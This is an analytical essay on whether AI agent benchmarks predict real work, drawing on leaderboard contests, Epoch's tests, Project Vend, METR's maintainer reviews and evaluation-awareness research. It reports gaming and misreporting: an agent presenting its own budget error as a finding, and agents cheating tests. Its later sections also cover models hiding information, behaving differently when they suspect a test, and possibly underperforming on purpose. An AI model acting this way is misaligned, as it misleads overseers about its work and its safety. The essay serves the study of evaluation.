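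A test also ends when the agent submits its work, so the score doesn't reflect what people would have to do afterwards, such as maintaining the code or apologising to a customer who received the wrong email.

### Public and hidden rankings

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) argues that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity, which it measures by correlating agents' ranks on a benchmark's own tasks with their ranks on new ones. Its most striking evidence comes from a contest with 149 teams, where the public and hidden rankings correlated at −0.13 on one of the two tracks. If that figure is reliable, that track's public leaderboard was useless for choosing an agent.

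*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which agents diagnosed faults and planned maintenance for industrial equipment such as chillers. All the teams had to use the same language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. On the planning track they could change only the prompts and planning code, and on the execution track only the code that carried out a fixed plan. The public leaderboard used 11 tasks, and the hidden round used 11 others about types of equipment the teams had not seen.

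Most of the 149 teams never got a score, and the correlation of −0.13 is based on only 13 teams. Those 13 had just five different public scores, so many were tied. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 71 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the true correlation could well be moderately positive.

Eleven tasks are also too few to measure an agent accurately. If an agent can solve 60 per cent of such tasks, its score on 11 of them has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 11), or about 15 percentage points, and the difference between its scores on two sets of 11 has a standard error of about 21 points. The public leader on the execution track fell from 72.73 to 45.45 per cent in the hidden round, the equivalent of going from eight tasks to five. That drop of 27 points is only 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due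 to chance.

The teams all used the same model, so they may also have been too similar to rank reliably. A buyer comparing different models would usually see larger differences between them, and the contest can't show how well a leaderboard ranks such models.

On the planning track, the correlation between 20 teams' public and hidden results was 0.69, so the public ranking was informative. The public scores were still too high, averaging 54.0 per cent against 42.7 per cent on the hidden tasks. Some of that drop was predictable, because the organisers used each team's best public entry, and the best of several attempts is usually partly due to luck. The public ranking also failed to separate elaborate entries from simple ones. An entry equivalent to the organisers' starter template tied for first place in the public ranking. On the hidden tasks, it matched a rival with a prompt more than four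 times as long and beat another with a prompt nine times as long.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* rightly calls the −0.13 "suggestive only", but later counts it as partial support for its position. The contest is good evidence that a small public leaderboard exaggerates how well agents will do on new tasks, but weak evidence that such a leaderboard can't rank them. Patel and colleagues also cite a comparison of six agent benchmarks, in which pairwise rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. General ability alone could explain much of that agreement.

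### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind SpireClimb, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In the first round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

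The score is the share of Epoch's requirements for human work that the model's output met. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the work. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

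A second round in November covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

The gap is large, but it was measured on only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would be a little over two standard errors, so it would probably be real, but the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to about 30.

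An overall index can hide such a gap because it averages across fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index at its launch but trailed it by three on software engineering. The software engineering score is more useful to an employer who needs a programmer.

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx, another test of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, made with 14 specialist partners. They too found the model weak at software engineering. The results from Epoch's test and GDPx can both be correct because the tests sample different work. An evaluation can predict performance on some kinds of real work and not others.

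In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) offers another explanation for the gap, which is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that AI graders score highly but bad at working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also describes user feedback as mostly negative. Epoch's staff graded by hand, so skill at getting high scores from AI graders would have helped less there. The explanation fits the results, but it is one observer's impression, and nobody has tested it.

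### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, has simulated a small business and helped run a real one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simulation, in which an agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee, orders stock by email and sets a vending machine's prices. The score is the business's worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, while a person who tried it once finished with about $840. In its worst run, the model sold nothing.

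Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Andon Labs and Anthropic then had a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The set-up was deliberately similar. According to Willison, the model was told that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It could take notes, search the web and talk to customers through Slack, the office's messaging system.

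The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the project's second phase, reports that employees had goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. So a profit in the simulation didn't predict a profit in the shop. The comparison is loose, because the simulation and the shop used different versions of Claude and there was only one shop.

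The simulation was a better guide to how the agent might fail. In some simulated runs, models misread delivery dates or forgot orders, then sent increasingly strange messages instead of recovering. The confusion about the blazer was a different episode, but the agent lost touch with the facts in a similar way. The simulation did not predict the problem with the tungsten cubes, because its customers bought according to a formula based on things like price and the weather and couldn't bargain for discounts.

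The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that in the second phase the business became profitable and opened in New York and London. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, but Anthropic had also given it new tools, so the improvement can't be attributed to the better models alone.

The Decoder points out that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still made legal errors. It was ready to set a price in advance for a large delivery of onions until an employee mentioned that American law has banned trade in onion futures since 1958. An evaluation that scored only profit would have recorded an improvement and missed this risk.

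### What maintainers think of code that passes

The most direct comparison of automatic scores with expert judgement comes from software. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project) reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

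Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 patches by people that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 per cent:

adjusted approval = share of AI patches approved / share of accepted human patches approved

For example, a model with 34 per cent of its patches approved gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. Maintainers' adjusted approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

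Some patches broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to the people who maintain the code. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models, so a comparison based on tests alone would have overrated it.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises a patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems with style. The study covers only 3 of the 12 projects, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Maintainers' approval seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

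In early 2025, METR also tested whether AI makes developers faster. Sixteen experienced developers carried out 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. At the time, the best models could resolve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems by themselves.

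That result is now out of date. In February 2026, METR published estimates from a second experiment with newer tools, in which AI cut task times by 18 per cent for developers who had taken part before and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR also considered them unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true saving was likely larger.

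The early slowdown doesn't contradict the test scores, which measured something different from what many readers had in mind. An agent that solves half of a set of well-defined problems on its own may still waste the time of an expert who has to check and correct its work.

### Cheating, harnesses and models that recognise a test

Cheating can raise an agent's score without making it any more useful. Suppose it solves a share s of the tasks honestly, and gets credit by undetected cheating on a share k of the rest. Then:

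score = s + (1 − s) × k

An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and passes 30 per cent of the rest by cheating scores 65 per cent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), which ranks it above an agent that solves 60 per cent and never cheats. Cheating can't inflate a score by more than the share of runs in which the agent cheats, so the effect would be negligible for the agents that cheated least in Gray Swan's test, but could account for most of the score of those that cheated most.

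Differences due to the harness can be just as large. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes an experiment in which Llama 4 Maverick answered questions about industrial equipment in two set-ups. Its accuracy was 50 to 68 per cent when it could look up background documents once per question, and about 90 per cent when it could search repeatedly and follow up what it found. With repeated searches, each answer took around two minutes instead of 9 to 20 seconds. There were only ten questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

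A harness can also distort a comparison between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the adapter that preserves its reasoning. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, points out that OpenAI's launch chart compared this result with scores older models got under less favourable conditions. Some of the lead on the chart is therefore due to the adapter.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models and people both found agent tests easier to spot than chatbot tests, perhaps because a simulated office is hard to make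 convincing.

An evaluation can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as some models do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its users. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory.

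Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misbehaves in 1 per cent of the runs it believes are tests and 5 per cent of those it believes are real. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 per cent. If it mistakes 10 per cent of real tasks for tests, its rate in real use will be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 per cent, over two and a half times the measured rate.

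An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. An agent can refrain from lying because it suspects a test, but suspecting a test won't help it write a working program if it lacks the skill. It could still do badly on purpose and look less capable than it is. Atari agents and AlphaZero had no concept of a test, so they couldn't have done this, and evaluators got no practice at dealing with it from the old game results.

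### Evaluations that come closer to work

Evaluators have answers to many of these problems, and the most obvious is to test agents on real jobs and have people judge the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

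This removes the automatic score, and the results are much lower than on most benchmarks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best score was 2.5 per cent at the index's launch in October 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3 and Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1. These figures show rapid progress on work that clients had paid for, but they are far too low to show that agents can replace freelancers. The projects are also separate jobs with a clear end, so the index can't measure how well an agent would work as a colleague over a year.

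Hidden tasks protect against memorised answers. AutomationBench keeps more than 600 of its tasks hidden, and we know that the maintenance contest's public scores were too high only because it had a hidden round. Testing models on a new release can also protect against memorisation. Epoch suspected that models did well at Slay the Spire because people have written about it for nearly a decade, so it also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17 per cent in the original. That setting is easier in the sequel, but a model that relied only on memory would have done badly. However, hidden tasks don't help if they are unlike the job.

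Reading the transcript of what an agent did can reveal errors that its score doesn't show. Someone who saw only that Astra had completed its pilot experiment might have accepted its finding about the failed runs. Human review is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use another model as the judge. In one industrial benchmark cited by Patel and colleagues, AI judges had an agreement score of 0.61, while human experts scored between 0.74 and 0.82 with one another (1 would be perfect agreement). AI judges are useful for choosing which transcripts people should read, but less useful as a replacement for human review.

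Evaluators have also begun to check the tests themselves. In October 2026, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found flaws in three and lacked the information to judge the other four.

Evaluation scores have sometimes correctly predicted how useful an agent would be at work. Epoch's first set of tasks included making a basic chart, and Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable one on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch dropped the task from its test and now partly automates that step in its daily work, as Hong and colleagues report. The prediction probably held because the test and the job were almost the same task, and the same people set the standard for both. In this respect, the test resembled the robot simulations that copied a particular room.

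### What one published score supports

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of its speed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI also says that Astra can update customer records and fill in online forms.

The score is reasonable evidence that Astra will be competent at the company's tasks, as long as they resemble those in the benchmark. Astra can evidently finish many long tasks on a computer. But if a job consists of five such tasks that must all be done correctly, a success rate of 72.6 per cent on each task gives a success rate of only about 20 per cent for the whole job (0.726⁵), assuming that failures are independent. To find out whether Astra is good enough, the company would have to run it on perhaps 200 of its own past cases, using its own software, and compare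 the results with a standard set beforehand. With 200 cases, the measured success rate would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

The score also gives some support to ranking Astra above Sol. How much depends on the number of tasks n. The standard error of the difference is about

√[(0.726 × 0.274 + 0.657 × 0.343) / n]

With 100 tasks this is 6.5 points, about as large as the 6.9-point lead. With 400 it is 3.3 points, and the lead would be hard to attribute to chance. Both models attempt the same tasks, which usually makes the comparison a little more precise. Even a statistically reliable lead on OSWorld would not show that the same model does better at work. Two models will rank in the same order on the benchmark and at work half the time by chance, so a proper test would measure many more models on both and check whether OSWorld predicts their order at work better than a general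 index does.

The score is almost worthless as evidence for a training method. Astra and Sol probably differ in their data, size and training, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. To credit one method, a researcher would have to train two models that differ only in that method, then test both on a problem the method wasn't designed for.

The score is least informative about failures. Astra failed 27.4 per cent of the time, but a failure could mean that it gave up, entered a wrong date or deleted somebody's files. Some of its successes could have come from cheating. The company would need to read transcripts of both successes and failures, and then watch a sample of real work in which other people's data is at stake. That sample would have to be large to catch rare failures. If reviewers find no destructive action in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as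 high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, an office that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a week would have about ten such accidents a week.
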